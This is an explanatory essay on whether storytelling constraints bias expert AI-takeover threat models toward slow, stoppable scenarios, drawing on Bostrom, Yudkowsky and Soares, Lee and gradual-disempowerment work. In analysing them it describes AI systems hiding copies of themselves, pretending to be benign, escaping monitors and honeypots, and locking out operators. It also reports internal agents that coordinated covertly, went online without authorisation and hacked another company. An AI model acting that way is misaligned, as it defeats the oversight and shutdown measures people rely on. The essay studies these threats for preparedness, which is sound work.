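# Do storytelling constraints bias expert threat models toward slow, contestable AI takeovers?

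## What slow, fast and contestable mean in an AI takeover

An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future and people cannot take it back. Specialists disagree about whether one will ever happen. The philosopher Adam Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that Yann LeCun has called the existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", while Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, take it seriously.

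There are no past AI takeovers to study, so people who worry about one often imagine it by writing scenarios or by having officials and experts play through a simulated crisis. Both formats need events that unfold in steps and people whose choices matter. This may lead experts to expect takeovers to be slower and easier to stop than they would be.

### Takeover and threat models

AI takeover excludes cases where a group of people uses AI to seize power for itself, which Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists separately as "human takeover". Takeover is also narrower than loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or ...". Takeover covers only the cases where regaining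 control is impossible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses "loss of control" even more broadly. It says that some loss of control happens in every complex system, and that people may recover from one that AI causes if their institutions can absorb the failure and rebuild.

A takeover can be irreversible without being fatal. Bales separates three things people might lose: freedom from illegitimate power over them, the capacity to build a decent life, and humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Takeover as defined above is closest to a permanent loss of the third.

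Writers also differ on whether a takeover requires the AI to seize power. Bales uses "takeover" only for cases where AI systems actively take power. The broader definition also covers people gradually handing decisions to AI until they can't take them back. The broader definition is better for studying storytelling bias, because the narrower one assumes from the start that every takeover has an attacker and a dramatic moment.

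A threat model describes how a harm could come about, so that people can decide what to prepare for. It need not describe the most likely future. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, compares threat modelling to NASA's risk modelling, where engineers look for failures plausible enough to deserve attention without having to show that any of them will occur. In Bales's model, harms such as disinformation and growing inequality compound one another into a catastrophe. Bales says at the start that he will assume, without arguing for it, that change stays slow enough for people to engage with it. This sets aside upheavals over weeks, days or hours.

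The paper is open about how it sets its pace, so readers shouldn't mistake that pace for a finding. The worry about storytelling is that writers may choose a pace because the plot needs it, without saying so. Such a pace would be a format effect, meaning a feature that is present because the format requires it, regardless of the evidence.

### Forecasts, scenarios and exercises

A forecast puts a date or a probability on an outcome. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), for example, estimates when AI will fully automate coding and when it will become much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A forecaster can give a 20 percent chance to a takeover that takes less than a week without saying anything more about it.

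A scenario is a written, step-by-step account of one way events could go. Its writer has to specify who does what, when they do it and how others react, even if the writer thinks this exact sequence has almost no chance of happening.

In a tabletop exercise, people in assigned roles talk through a developing crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the research organisation RAND ran four times. Ten to sixteen participants play senior members of the US National Security Council for two hours. In the first turn, they face a massive cyberattack, and the government is struggling to identify who is behind it. In the second, set about a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible and are spreading through the world's digital infrastructure.

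RAND's designers wrote that scenario beforehand. The exercise would be a wargame if a player controlled the rogue agents and the outcome depended on both sides' moves. People use these terms loosely, and RAND itself has called its tabletop exercises games.

In a red-team exercise, a team plays the adversary against an actual system or plan, for example by trying to get an AI agent past a company's monitoring software. The exercise needs a target and rules of engagement but hardly any plot, which makes it a useful comparison for the other formats.

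### Four quantities that often get merged

*Takeoff* is the rise of AI from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how long that takes. People use "fast" and "slow" to mean different lengths of time, so it is safer to give the number. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a takeoff fast if it happens over months, weeks or days. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped much of this debate, called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days and moderate if it took months or years. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises his slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries. A three-month takeoff is therefore fast for Cotton-Barratt and Ord but moderate for Bostrom, and in current debate people often describe a takeoff of a few years as slow.

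"Takeoff" can also refer to different things. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* distinguishes how fast AI capabilities improve from how fast their impact grows. A system could improve rapidly inside a laboratory while life outside changed little.

The other quantities concern the takeover itself, and it helps to mark three moments. Let *t₀* be the AI's first step toward control, *t₁* the moment people learn of the attempt, and *t₂* the point of no return. Then:

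- takeover duration = *t₂* − *t₀*
- warning window = *t₂* − *t₁*, or zero if people learn of the attempt only after *t₂*

People cannot learn of an attempt before it starts, so the warning window is never longer than the takeover. A takeover that lasts an hour gives at most an hour's warning. One that lasts ten years might give nine years' warning or none, depending on how well the AI hides and how hard people look. (Looking is a field of work in its own right: Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, take "indications and warning" as their subject.)

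A takeover is *contestable* if people could still stop it after learning of it. The warning window is the time between learning of the takeover and the point of no return. People need some time, *r*, to agree on a response and carry it out. The takeover is contestable in practice only if the warning window is longer than *r* and some available response would work.

The speed of a takeoff, the length of a takeover and the amount of warning can differ widely, as an invented timeline shows. Suppose a laboratory's system matches its human researchers on 1 March and is far beyond them by 5 March. For the next fourteen months it does its job well while hiding copies of itself in rented data centres. One morning in May of the following year, an engineer finds a copy. By the afternoon the others have spread too widely for anyone to remove. The takeoff lasted four days and the takeover fourteen months,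 but people had about six hours of warning, so they could contest the takeover only if they could arrange a worldwide shutdown in that time.

In Bostrom's outline of a takeover, as *Superintelligence 8* summarises it, the AI's intelligence first rises explosively. The AI then makes a long-term plan, prepares covertly and "pretends to be nice" before it acts openly. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that this covert phase could last much longer, because a digital agent does not age and can be patient.

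Now suppose the climb takes eight years. Over that time, people put AI systems in charge of power grids, freight and much of the armed forces, and none of the systems acts against anyone. Then one night they lock out their human operators. The first alarm reaches a person after thirty minutes, and ten minutes later no one can get back in. The takeoff is slow by current usage, but the takeover lasts forty minutes.

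Fast takeoffs can be contestable, too. At the end of a three-week takeoff, a system might start copying itself to an outside data centre, where it would need ten days to get beyond anyone's reach. If a monitor catches the transfer within the hour, staff at both sites can cut the power the same afternoon. A five-year takeoff could be harder to contest. Governments might discover in January that AI systems are gathering control of the chip supply, and have until September to act. Those eight months would be of little use if the only remedy were a joint shutdown that a dozen states would need two years to negotiate.

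The point of no return is the hardest of these moments to place. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that it is the moment that matters, and that it may come years before an AI is visibly in charge. In one of his examples, a superhuman system is still confined to its developers' computers. Nobody knows how to give it acceptable goals, rivals are about to build their own, and there is no time left to persuade them of the danger. The conquest might then take years, but the outcome is already fixed. This case fits the definitions above poorly, because the point of no return comes before any AI has acted, which makes the duration negative. It is still useful for reading scenarios, because a story can depict years of open struggle that all take place after the last real chance to prevent a takeover.

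These quantities are easy to confuse. According to the AI safety textbook from the French centre CeSIA, the key advantage of a slow takeoff is that it "provides time to adapt and respond". That is reasonable if it means time to study weaker systems and fix their faults before stronger ones arrive, but a slow takeoff doesn't guarantee that anyone will get warning of a particular takeover attempt. Takeoff speed probably does affect the other three quantities, since a slower takeoff gives people more years to build detectors and rehearse shutdowns, but that connection needs an argument each time.

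### A chain of three claims

The argument that storytelling biases expert threat models consists of three claims. They are that the format favours slow, winnable plots, that the resulting scenarios are unrepresentative of the takeovers that could happen, and that experts' beliefs or plans shift accordingly.

Counting slow scenarios would not show that the storytelling format made them slow. *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) sets out to explain how the many scenarios proposed by then relate to one another and what each assumes. If most scenarios in such a collection were slow, their writers might simply expect a slow takeoff. Better evidence would be a writer or exercise designer admitting that they stretched the timeline to make the scenario playable, or the same experts giving a slower pace in a story than in a forecast.

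There is no record of real AI takeovers to show whether the scenarios are representative. We have to compare them with evidence other than stories, such as models of AI progress, surveys, and technical arguments about how quickly an AI could gain control, and all of these are shaky. Before making that comparison, we also need to know what the scenarios are supposed to represent. A set of threat models chosen because the cases are worth preparing for will not match the probabilities of different kinds of takeover.

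Showing that storytelling constraints bias expert threat models requires evidence about the experts themselves. Ideally, researchers would ask experts for their estimates before and after they read a scenario or took part in an exercise, and compare them with experts who did neither. A change in budgets or contingency plans would also be evidence, even if stated beliefs did not change, since agencies may prepare for whatever they last rehearsed.

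One of these claims can be false while the others are true. Airline pilots practise engine failures in the simulator far more often than they meet them in the air, because a session in which nothing went wrong would teach them little. This format makes the sessions very unrepresentative of ordinary flying, yet pilots don't board an aircraft expecting to lose an engine. AI experts may discount their own scenarios in the same way, but they have no record of ordinary takeovers to correct their expectations, as pilots do with thousands of uneventful flights. It is also possible that the format favours slow takeovers and that most possible takeovers are in fact slow, in which case the bias does little harm.

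### Why the warning window matters

These distinctions matter mostly because they affect when people must act. Gruetzemacher describes a response to a rogue AI in which people first cut off the infrastructure it runs on, such as data centres, networks and power, then remove the threat before switching anything back on. This kind of plan is useless if people learn of the takeover attempt too late, and Gruetzemacher concedes that some incidents could move faster than people can make decisions. Bostrom describes the extreme case in *Superintelligence*: "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." In that case, only measures taken beforehand can help.

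Some preparation can make recovery possible, though very expensive, where it would otherwise have been impossible. Gruetzemacher recommends physical, human-controlled shutdown switches for energy infrastructure, and autonomous machines whose hardware requires cryptographic authorisation before they act. People have to install these long before any crisis. In the notation above, such measures shorten *r* or delay *t₂*.

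*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where fifteen to twenty senior officials at a time played Cabinet members. The RAND team behind the American exercises expects US policy on advanced AI to develop mainly through crises and specific incidents, because the technology's effects are so uncertain. Developing policy this way makes sense if the crises leave time to learn from them. Participants in the American sessions asked for a detailed response plan before any crisis hit. Experts who overestimate how much warning they will get will put too much into crisis response and too little into prevention, while those who underestimate it may neglect cheap measures that would have worked.

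There are three main views of how stories affect expectations about AI takeover. The first is that they make takeovers seem too slow and too winnable. This would be a case of what Bostrom calls good-story bias, the habit of overrating futures that make good stories because they feel familiar. The second is that stories need a villain and a decisive moment, so they make takeovers seem too sudden and leave out the gradual loss of control. The third, held by defenders of the slow scenarios, is that authors choose them for good reasons, either because they think slow takeovers are more likely or because planning is most useful where people can still change the outcome.

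## The view that stories make takeovers too slow and too winnable

Bostrom named good-story bias in *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of ways humanity could go extinct or permanently lose most of its potential. In section 8.5, he asks whether psychology gives us reason to revise our estimates of these risks. We should suspect ourselves of good-story bias if our sense of which futures are realistic comes from films, television and novels, where people encounter much of what they hear about the future.

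As an example, Bostrom asks when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no successor. Such an ending may be much more probable than one in which heroes fight off monsters or robot warriors, but "it wouldn't be much fun to watch". He suggests that people who think they have this bias may want to give more credence to boring hypotheses and less to dramatic ones. That would shift probability toward the risks that are hardest to turn into a story, and might raise the total probability of an existential catastrophe.

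Bostrom's argument depends on the supposition that fiction shapes people's expectations. He offers no data to support it, and in the next paragraph he calls the evidence on how people misjudge risk ambiguous. Some of the studies he cites find that the public overestimates common dangers, while another finds that people may estimate them fairly rationally. He adds that even firm findings about personal risks might not carry over to existential ones.

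Bostrom also doesn't say how large the correction should be. Suppose an expert thinks slow takeovers are nine times as likely as fast ones, and a lifetime of stories has tripled those odds. The corrected odds are three to one, so the expert should lower the probability of a slow takeover from 90 percent to 75 percent, which still makes it more likely than a fast one. The factor of three is invented, and he gives no way to estimate the real one.

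Good-story bias favours slow AI takeovers only if they make better stories than fast ones. Bostrom's own list of risks suggests that they do. In his entry on badly programmed superintelligence, people ask an AI to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom describes the whole disaster in one sentence, and a novelist would struggle to make a long story out of it.

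### Fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) that films can distort people's expectations even when people know they are fiction. He found that people kept responding to talk of advanced AI by bringing up *The Terminator*. They treated the film as a precedent rather than a prophecy, as if its events had happened on another planet and might happen here too. *The Matrix*, he writes, makes people think of robot armies defeating humans "after a long struggle", so they discuss who would win and never consider a superintelligence that wins almost at once, using technology nobody else has.

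Yudkowsky also objects to using even realistic stories to think about the future. A forecaster can spread probability over many possibilities, but a novelist has to pick one for every detail. The novelist can't write that the hero is carrying a titanium sword with 30 percent probability and an iron crowbar with 20 percent.

He measures the evidence needed in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities still open. If a detailed future like that of *The Matrix* is one possibility among 2¹⁰⁰, it takes 98 bits to narrow the field to four candidates. It is sensible to ask about *The Matrix* in particular only after that narrowing, and someone who starts with the question has skipped nearly all the work.

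In a later book chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky puts the point more bluntly: "Dramatic logic is not logic." Aspiring writers learn that they can't defend an unbelievable event by saying that something similar really happened. In a footnote, he connects this to Bostrom's bias and adds that some good stories aren't labelled as fiction. Expert scenarios are among these stories. Their writers may know far more than a screenwriter, but they also have to choose a single line of events and make it believable.

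Yudkowsky gives himself as an example of a specialist who fell for fictional evidence. In a discussion about AI, someone cited a character from Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* as evidence that linking brains to computers wouldn't make people much smarter. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about the abilities of a man who didn't exist. This is only an anecdote, and it concerns intelligence, not speed, but it shows that even an active critic of this mistake can make it.

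### What the authors of the Sable story said about its pace

The most direct evidence that plots slow takeovers down also comes from Yudkowsky. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would by default wipe out humanity. Three chapters tell the story of Sable, a fictional AI that escapes from its developer, Galvanic, and eventually kills everyone. On the book's website, they explain many of their choices in writing it.

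In the note *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they wanted "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario, among plausible scenarios". Galvanic could have simply told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could then have jumped from the opening of chapter 7 to chapter 9, where Sable is superintelligent. They consider this entirely plausible, but decided against it because "going too quickly would have made the scenario feel less plausible". By their own account, the story format clearly affected the pace of the takeover.

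They cite the public announcement of the atomic bomb in August 1945 and the release of ChatGPT in 2022 as evidence that reality moves in leaps. ChatGPT arrived a year after experts were saying that AI wouldn't master language soon. These examples are better evidence that change can come with little warning than that it happens fast. The bomb astonished the public, but many thousands of people had spent about three years building it in secret.

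*Why did you pick this setup?* calls its own story "more plausible, and thus less realistic". "Plausible" here means believable to a reader, and "realistic" means similar to what would actually happen. The piece predicts that the real future will be full of strange details, any of which would strain belief in a story. It compares the problem to describing social media, globalisation and obesity to someone in 1925, when most people had never driven a car or seen a refrigerator.

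Yudkowsky and Soares also adjusted how much resistance the humans put up. According to *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, they gave the company AI supervisors and honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave that test an AI's behavior, "to provide a challenge to Sable". If Galvanic had taken no precautions, readers might have attributed Sable's success to the authors' cynicism about AI companies. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the most reckless real companies to be much less careful than Galvanic.

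Some of their choices brought events forward. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, they explain that a more cautious company might have held its AI until a much smarter version escaped, years later. They found that story less realistic and also harder to write, because it needs a more capable AI and a more distant future. They also say they kept Sable relatively unintelligent for as long as possible. The easier story therefore had a weaker AI escaping earlier. A weaker AI probably needs longer to win, so the same constraint can make a takeover start too soon and then go too slowly.

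They don't attribute every choice to storytelling. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* describes the ending, in which Sable pushes technology close to the limits of physics, as their "actual best guess". This makes their account of the pacing more credible, since they were evidently willing to say when a choice reflected their beliefs.

The notes are much weaker evidence that stories make takeovers too *winnable*, because everyone dies in this story. Yudkowsky and Soares place the point of no return, "in a sense", at the moment when Galvanic carries on despite the warning signs, and they think it is too late once such an AI has escaped. On that account, the slow expansion happens after the last real chance to stop the takeover. They don't think humanity had many chances, though the story may leave readers feeling that it did.

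### How plot slows events down

A writer who wants readers to follow a takeover has to show what causes what, but much of what a fast AI does is impossible to show. During one sixteen-hour run in the book, Sable has over a trillion units of thought, which would take a person fourteen thousand years even if each were worth only one English word. The plot therefore has to advance through actions that readers can picture. If those actions are things like earning money, recruiting helpers and building laboratories, the takeover unfolds on human timescales.

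But a detailed story can describe a fast event. A thriller can spend three hundred pages on a robbery that lasts an hour. The need for clear causes slows a fictional takeover only when the writer explains it through steps that take people weeks or months.

Simplifying a story can also shorten it. AI in Context retold the Sable story as a video and published a list of its changes to the book's version. To fit the story and the book's main arguments into forty minutes, the team simplified or cut several plot points, and they give the multiple waves of the book's pandemic as an example of its extra complexity. They also made Sable more like current AI by running it as many separate copies instead of one mind spread across 200,000 chips. They made this change not just for simplicity but to show that a risky scenario might not need any major breakthrough.

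Human characters also need something to do, so they must learn of the danger in time to respond. This matters even more in an exercise than in a novel, because officials who have set aside two hours to practise making decisions will gain little if they hear in the first minute that they have already lost. RAND's exercise, with its week between turns, gives them decisions to make.

Writers and exercise designers can avoid this by putting the important choices before the takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares do so when Galvanic decides to keep going, and an exercise could likewise begin a year before any AI escapes, with officials choosing which safeguards to pay for. The takeover itself could then last ten minutes. The need for choices makes a takeover slow only when people are meant to respond while it is under way.

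Suspense depends more on winnability than on speed. A ten-minute bomb timer can hold an audience as long as someone might still cut the wire. Yudkowsky and Soares found that it can be hard to tell a compelling story when every path leads to the same endpoint. Their careful company is one response to that difficulty, and Bostrom's victorious heroes are a cruder one. Tragedy is an obvious exception, and the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reveals the book's ending. But a tragic story can still give the losing side near misses, which an expert might remember as opportunities.

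The remaining difficulty is depicting the AI's methods. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare a superintelligence to Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. They can easily predict that Stockfish would beat them, but not which moves it would make, because that would require playing as well as it does. A novelist who can't predict a superintelligence's moves has to either leave them out, which looks like cheating, or use moves that a human could think of, which people are more likely to see coming and know how to counter.

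One writer told a story of rapid AI self-improvement in which, one day, everyone in the world suddenly dies. When a reader complained that it skipped all the intermediate steps, the writer replied that any guess at the technology would make the story less likely to be true. The writer thinks slow takeoffs are far more likely than fast ones, so some people who don't expect a sudden takeover also notice how hard it is to write about.

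The writer's reply follows from a basic rule of probability, that *A* and *B* together can't be more likely than *A* alone. Two cases in Yudkowsky's chapter on biases show why this matters for stories. If seven independent events each have a 90 percent chance of happening, the chance that all seven happen is 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent. If each has a 10 percent chance instead, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 percent. People tend to overestimate the first figure and underestimate the second.

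A slow takeover told in seven plausible steps resembles the first case. A fast takeover that could happen in any of seven ways resembles the second, but a story can follow only one of them. A reader who correctly dismisses that one as a long shot may still underestimate the overall risk. Treating the seven ways as independent makes the fast takeover look more likely than it is, though. Real methods would share obstacles, such as an AI's need for people or machines to act for it, so if one failed, others probably would too. Yudkowsky says that predictions of the form "this or that or something else" sound "awkward and unpoetic". In *Resources for Part II*, he and Soares accept that the problem applies to Sable, since a handful of plausible choices is enough to make any particular path very unlikely.

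This argument explains why sudden takeovers make unconvincing stories, but it doesn't show that they are likely, because slow takeovers can also happen in many ways. Similarly, in the chess comparison, we can't infer from Stockfish's expected win whether it will take twenty moves or eighty. The prediction that Stockfish will win also assumes that both sides start with the same pieces, and a grandmaster with an extra queen can beat it. Whether an AI would win, and how quickly it could do so, depends partly on what it controls at the start.

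### Whether the notes tell us anything about beliefs

Yudkowsky and Soares believed in fast AI progress long before they wrote about Sable. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a critical review of their book, Collier traces this belief to Yudkowsky's writing in the 2000s and complains that neither author can update his beliefs. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would pass from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, but Collier thinks it has spent plenty of time in between.

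If the two writers' beliefs were that fixed, writing a slow story didn't change them. Their notes show that the story format affected the text, and that they knew this and kept their expectations separate from the plot. The evidence from these two experts seems to weaken the claim that storytelling shifts experts' beliefs.

The notes also don't establish that slow takeovers are unrepresentative. When Yudkowsky and Soares say that a realistic story would have moved faster, they are comparing Sable with their own expectations, which many specialists reject. They also have a reason to say so, because it helps defend the book as well as explain it. If a critic finds a step in the story unconvincing, Yudkowsky and Soares can reply, and may well be right, that the step is there only for the reader's benefit and that the book's case rests on the arguments in Part I.

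Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. Collier disagrees, because the book claims humanity will get only one try at aligning a superintelligence. She thinks that claim makes sense only if there is a sharp break between the AI systems people can study safely and the ones that could kill them. If Yudkowsky is right, he gave up little by slowing the story down, which may be why he was willing to do it. Any writers who think speed is central to the danger would have more reason to keep the pace they expect.

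Collier also says that fast takeoff plays a major role in the Sable chapters, even though Yudkowsky and Soares tried to make events in them especially slow. Both can be right, because "slow" means slow by Yudkowsky and Soares's standards. According to Collier, most AI safety researchers are much less convinced than they are that a single AI will rapidly gain the power to defeat all of humanity. Even the slowed-down Sable story could make a takeover seem faster to a researcher who had expected many years of gradual change.

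## The view that stories make takeovers too sudden

The technology writer Timothy B. Lee thinks stories have biased expectations toward sudden takeovers. In Understanding AI's *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* (2024), he argues that people who fear an AI takeover picture it the way screenwriters picture history, with too few characters and one event that changes everything. He objects to how simple these plots are, not to their resemblance to science fiction, since self-driving cars and talking computers also sounded like science fiction a generation ago.

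Lee's main example is *The Imitation Game*, a film about Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking. The film's Turing leads about six mathematicians. He realises in a bar that German messages repeat stock phrases, races back to his machine and breaks the codes in less than three minutes. In reality, thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, cryptographers already understood this kind of attack, and Turing and his colleagues spent months refining their methods. Lee thinks accounts of a rapid takeoff to one dominant AI make the same mistakes by compressing long collective work into a turning point and centring on a single exceptional figure. They also give machines human ambition, as films tend to do.

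### The turning point

In these accounts, the turning point comes when an AI reaches general intelligence and starts redesigning itself. Lee replies that AI was already helping to build its successors in 2024, and no such moment had occurred. He counts more than thirty places in Meta's Llama 3.1 paper where the company used Llama-based models to filter or generate training data. Meanwhile, Meta's human team grew, from about 170 credited people for Llama 2 to 736 for Llama 3.1. Lee thought AI agents might write 80 to 95 percent of the code for new models within a few years, but he expected no clear handover from human programmers. Even if one came, AI would already be doing most of the work, so productivity wouldn't necessarily jump.

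Lee's guess about code was good. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80 percent of its approved code by May 2026. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, which also fits Lee's picture.

The best reply, from a reader's comment under the essay, is that self-improvement becomes the dominant force only once AI has taken over the last few human bottlenecks. If AI does 90 percent of the research instantly and people do the remaining 10 percent at their usual pace, research goes ten times as fast as before. If people do only 1 percent, it goes a hundred times as fast. On this view, we should expect a long period in which AI does most of the work without any explosion, even if a rapid takeoff follows.

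Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works this out formally. Let *L* be the number of human researchers and *α* the share of research tasks that AI can do. However good AI is at those tasks, research output can't exceed

*L* / (1 − *α*)^(1/(1 − *σ*))

where *σ*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another. If it can't make up for it at all, *σ* is 0 and the formula gives the same tenfold and hundredfold limits as the example. With Tadepalli's baseline value of 0.61, halving the share of tasks that only humans can do raises the limit almost sixfold. Getting near the limit also requires enough computing power, used efficiently enough, to run a very large AI workforce.

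In this model AI never takes over every task, but progress can still keep accelerating if the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks fast enough and AI researchers become cheap enough to run. A rapid takeoff can therefore happen without a turning point. Even if Lee is right that nobody will be able to name the day when AI took over AI research, the future may not "look a lot like the past", as Lee expects.

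Forethought, in *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), separates how long the handover takes from how much faster progress is afterwards. An extremely sudden handover is unlikely, because training a leading model takes about three months and AI will learn different research tasks at different times. But estimates of the initial speed-up in software research, which Forethought calls very speculative, range from 2 to 20 times. Lee's evidence from Meta is about the handover, so we can learn little from it about the pace that follows.

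The AI researcher Nathan Lambert offers a better argument for Lee's side in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. Lambert accepts that AI is improving itself but expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. One researcher can gain a lot from three or four AI agents, but few people could think up 300 tasks a day for them, and Lambert expects AI systems to hit the same problem. Researchers also have to balance many goals, while automated research works best on a single measurable goal. If Lambert is right, the final human bottlenecks could remain for a long time.

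### The lone genius and the ambitious machine

Film-makers like characters with unique powers, such as Spider-Man and the Jedi. Lee sees Bostrom's superintelligence as one of these, a single system that outgrows everyone else and takes control of the world. He doubts there would be only one. The world has far more computing power than one copy of a model can use efficiently, so a company will make the most of a new model by running many copies for different customers. A person loses to the best chess software but has a much fairer fight with equally good software helping them. Similarly, people could ask their own superhuman assistants how to stop a chatbot that was trying to take over.

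This works only if different people control the copies and each copy is loyal to its user. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use their new systems internally first. They estimate that once AI can match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of researchers. Copies may also cooperate without being asked. Chan and colleagues describe how OpenAI set roughly 1,200 internal agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. This was far short of a takeover, but it shows that copies of an AI won't necessarily restrain one another.

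Lee's last objection is to the assumption that AI systems will be ambitious, which even writers who expect no fast takeoff make. Holden Karnofsky and Dan Hendrycks imagine billions of AI systems that gradually become richer and more powerful than people. Lee thinks this relies on an intuition that AI systems will have human traits such as greed. His counterexample is the software that drives Waymo's robotaxis, which has no personality and forgets everything at the end of each ride. He pointed out that ChatGPT also started afresh with every conversation.

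The usual reply, made by the writer Gwern Branwen in 2016, is that competition will favour AI systems that act for themselves, because waiting for human approval is slow. Lee answers that AI can handle the tactics while people keep the strategy, just as a robotaxi steers but its passenger picks the destination. He also rejects the objection that people won't understand a superintelligence's advice, calling the misunderstood genius another film cliché. The real Turing explained his ideas well enough for others to use them, and hundreds of women learned to operate his machines.

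The reader who raised the human bottlenecks responds to this too, arguing that companies and armies that defer to AI will beat those that don't, so even an AI that only gives advice ends up in charge. This is a strong objection to Lee because it doesn't depend on the AI wanting anything. But it also describes a takeover with no turning point and no supervillain, so it doesn't support the kind of story Lee complains about.

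Lee shows that some takeover scenarios resemble films, but that isn't enough to show that films influenced the scenarios or that the scenarios are wrong. Bostrom gave reasons for expecting rapid self-improvement, and the fact that a screenwriter could use them doesn't weaken them. Lee and Yudkowsky also draw opposite lessons from *The Matrix*. Lee treats the red pill as a typical Hollywood turning point, while Yudkowsky complained that the film makes people imagine a long war against machines. Both could be right, since film-makers often show the invention of AI quickly and then spend much longer on the fight. Someone who learned about AI from films might therefore expect a faster takeoff and a slower takeover than is realistic.

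### Boring apocalypses

Other critics think the focus on dramatic events hides disasters that involve no fight at all. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a chapter they first presented in 2016, argue that researchers who study existential risk concentrate on single events that would directly kill everyone within a fairly short time. They propose a broader formula:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

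A hazard is an outside source of danger, a vulnerability is a weakness in human society, and exposure is where the two meet. An earthquake threatens a city only if the city is in an earthquake zone and its buildings or institutions would fail in a quake. Because these factors multiply, a minor shock can ruin a fragile society, and a robust one might survive a much worse shock. Nobody knows how to measure the factors for civilisation as a whole, so the formula is more useful for deciding what to investigate than for calculating risk.

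Their AI examples are undramatic. AI surveillance might help stop someone from engineering a pandemic, but it could also help a totalitarian regime choose whom to repress, or reveal the location of nuclear forces that deter attack because they are hidden. Unemployment, automated cyberattacks and propaganda might make people so distrustful that governments pass bad laws in a hurry and stop cooperating on other dangers.

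Liu and colleagues write that "historically civilisational collapses are boring", and suggest that slow, indirect routes to disaster may be more likely than spectacular ones, but they don't estimate how much more likely. They say researchers focus narrowly because of how they define existential risk, so a taste for drama is at most an additional explanation. Many of the disasters they describe also wouldn't be AI takeovers, because a society can collapse without AI gaining control of anything.

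The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano applied a similar idea to AI takeover in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thinks failure probably won't match the "stereotyped image" of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone. One reader, summarizing the piece in the online discussion *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*, adds that such descriptions are often "stylised for good story-telling". Christiano's account begins with a slow catastrophe in which machine learning makes people better at getting whatever they can measure, but it also includes AI systems that seek influence and can eventually cause sudden breakdowns.

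### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario with almost no drama. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because none of these systems can run without human work and thought. If AI replaces that work, people lose influence they may never have noticed they had.

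For over a century, about 60 percent of US GDP has gone to paying for labour. If AI can do the same work better and more cheaply, companies that keep their human workers will lose out to those that replace them. People then earn less, spend less and have less influence over what the economy produces. Governments that live on taxes from AI companies have less reason to listen to their citizens, as in some oil-rich states now. Once machines have replaced police and soldiers, nobody is left to refuse an order. Culture changes too, because beliefs that ruin a community have tended to disappear with it, but AI systems could keep spreading them without human believers.

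Kulveit and colleagues think that using one of these systems to correct another may only move the problem. For example, if the state taxed AI profits to support people who lose their jobs, those people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies that profit from AI could also use their wealth to lobby governments and sway public opinion, which would bring them still more wealth.

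This account has no villain. Every AI system may do what its owner asks, while companies, governments and consumers follow ordinary incentives. It has no climax either, since AI never needs to make a sudden leap in ability and there may be no recognisable moment of defeat. In the milder version, the economy booms, crime falls and public services improve while people lose their say in how any of it works.

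*t₀* and *t₁* are hard to place on this timeline, because no AI takes a first step toward control and there is no attempt for anyone to discover. The point of no return, *t₂*, could pass on a day when nothing unusual seems to happen. People might have decades to change course, yet never get a clear warning.

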